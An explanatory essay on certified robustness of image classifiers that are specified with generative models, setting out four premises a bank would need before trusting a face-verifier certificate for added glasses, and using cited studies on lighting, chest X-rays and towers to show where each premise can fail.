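### From generated images to real ones

Suppose a bank proves that its face verifier gives the right answer for every image that an editor can make by adding glasses to a customer's portrait. It would like to conclude that glasses can't cause an error at the counter. That conclusion needs four further premises:

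1. The proof covers the whole system that the bank runs.
2. The editor can produce the picture that the camera will take.
3. Every image in the certified set still shows the customer.
4. An attacker changes nothing except the glasses.

The first premise can fail even when the mathematics is correct. AuditAI's proof starts from the latent code, so it doesn't cover the encoder that turns a photograph into that code. A smoothed classifier has to be deployed with its vote over random perturbations, because the guarantee doesn't apply to the underlying network alone.

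Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, address the second premise. They train a generator g on pairs of pictures of the same scene before and after a real change, such as different lighting. The certified set is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

which again has a budget on the latent code z. For a real altered picture x̃, they then look for the closest image in S(x) and measure the remaining distance. If it is small for pairs that the generator has not seen, there is evidence that the set covers real changes.

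This is much better than assuming that the generator is accurate, but some error remains. For lighting, the average error was 0.006. If this is a mean squared difference on pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical difference is about 0.077, or 20 brightness levels out of 255. Pixel attacks fool ordinary classifiers with 8 levels or fewer, so a classifier could give the real picture a different answer from the certified image closest to it. A proof could account for this error by also covering all pixel changes of that size around every generated image, but that would be far harder. The correction by Hao and colleagues works in a similar way, but it needs a limit on the error for every relevant image, which tests on a sample can't establish.

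The method also depends on suitable pairs. Photographing people with and without glasses is easy, while photographs of natural ageing take decades to collect.

The third premise, which is about labels, can be checked by people. Bharadhwaj and colleagues asked workers to tell generated chest X-rays from real ones. The workers' guesses were close to chance up to ε = 1 but more than 70% correct from ε = 4, so the researchers advise against reporting certificates for such large ranges. Even a realistic image may not show the intended diagnosis. A separate pneumonia classifier agreed with the intended diagnosis on 85% of generated images at ε = 0.5 and 75% at ε = 2. Some disagreements may be classifier errors, but others may occur because the image's true label had changed.

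The fourth premise is the weakest when someone is trying to cause an error. Qiu and colleagues almost never fooled the verifiers by varying only the attribute value, so a certificate for that line of images might hold for nearly every portrait. They succeeded by adjusting the editor's feature maps, and the resulting images would lie outside the certificate even though each began as a change to one attribute.

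Bharadhwaj and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with pictures of towers. Of 1,000 images certified at ε = 0.5, they counted 96 as vulnerable to pixel attacks. They take this as a sign that the certificates mostly hold for real pixel changes, but an attacker would choose from the 96 vulnerable images.

The fourth premise matters less without an attacker, because nobody is searching for a pattern that fools the verifier. A certificate backed by real test photographs can then be useful evidence of a model's robustness to ordinary changes in glasses or lighting.

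Better generators would help with the second and third premises, though they can make proofs harder. Mirman and colleagues note that better models break a latent line into more segments, which takes more memory to track. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which uses generative models to specify real-world changes, reports that the classifiers it can verify are still smaller than popular networks such as ResNet. Smoothing avoids this limit on size, but its guarantee covers only the changes the generator can make.

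The same work describes a mismatch between specification and reality as common and often unavoidable. It recommends that people check both the generated changes and the errors the verifier finds. Such checks can remove bad images from the certified set, but finding the real changes missing from it requires new photographs.
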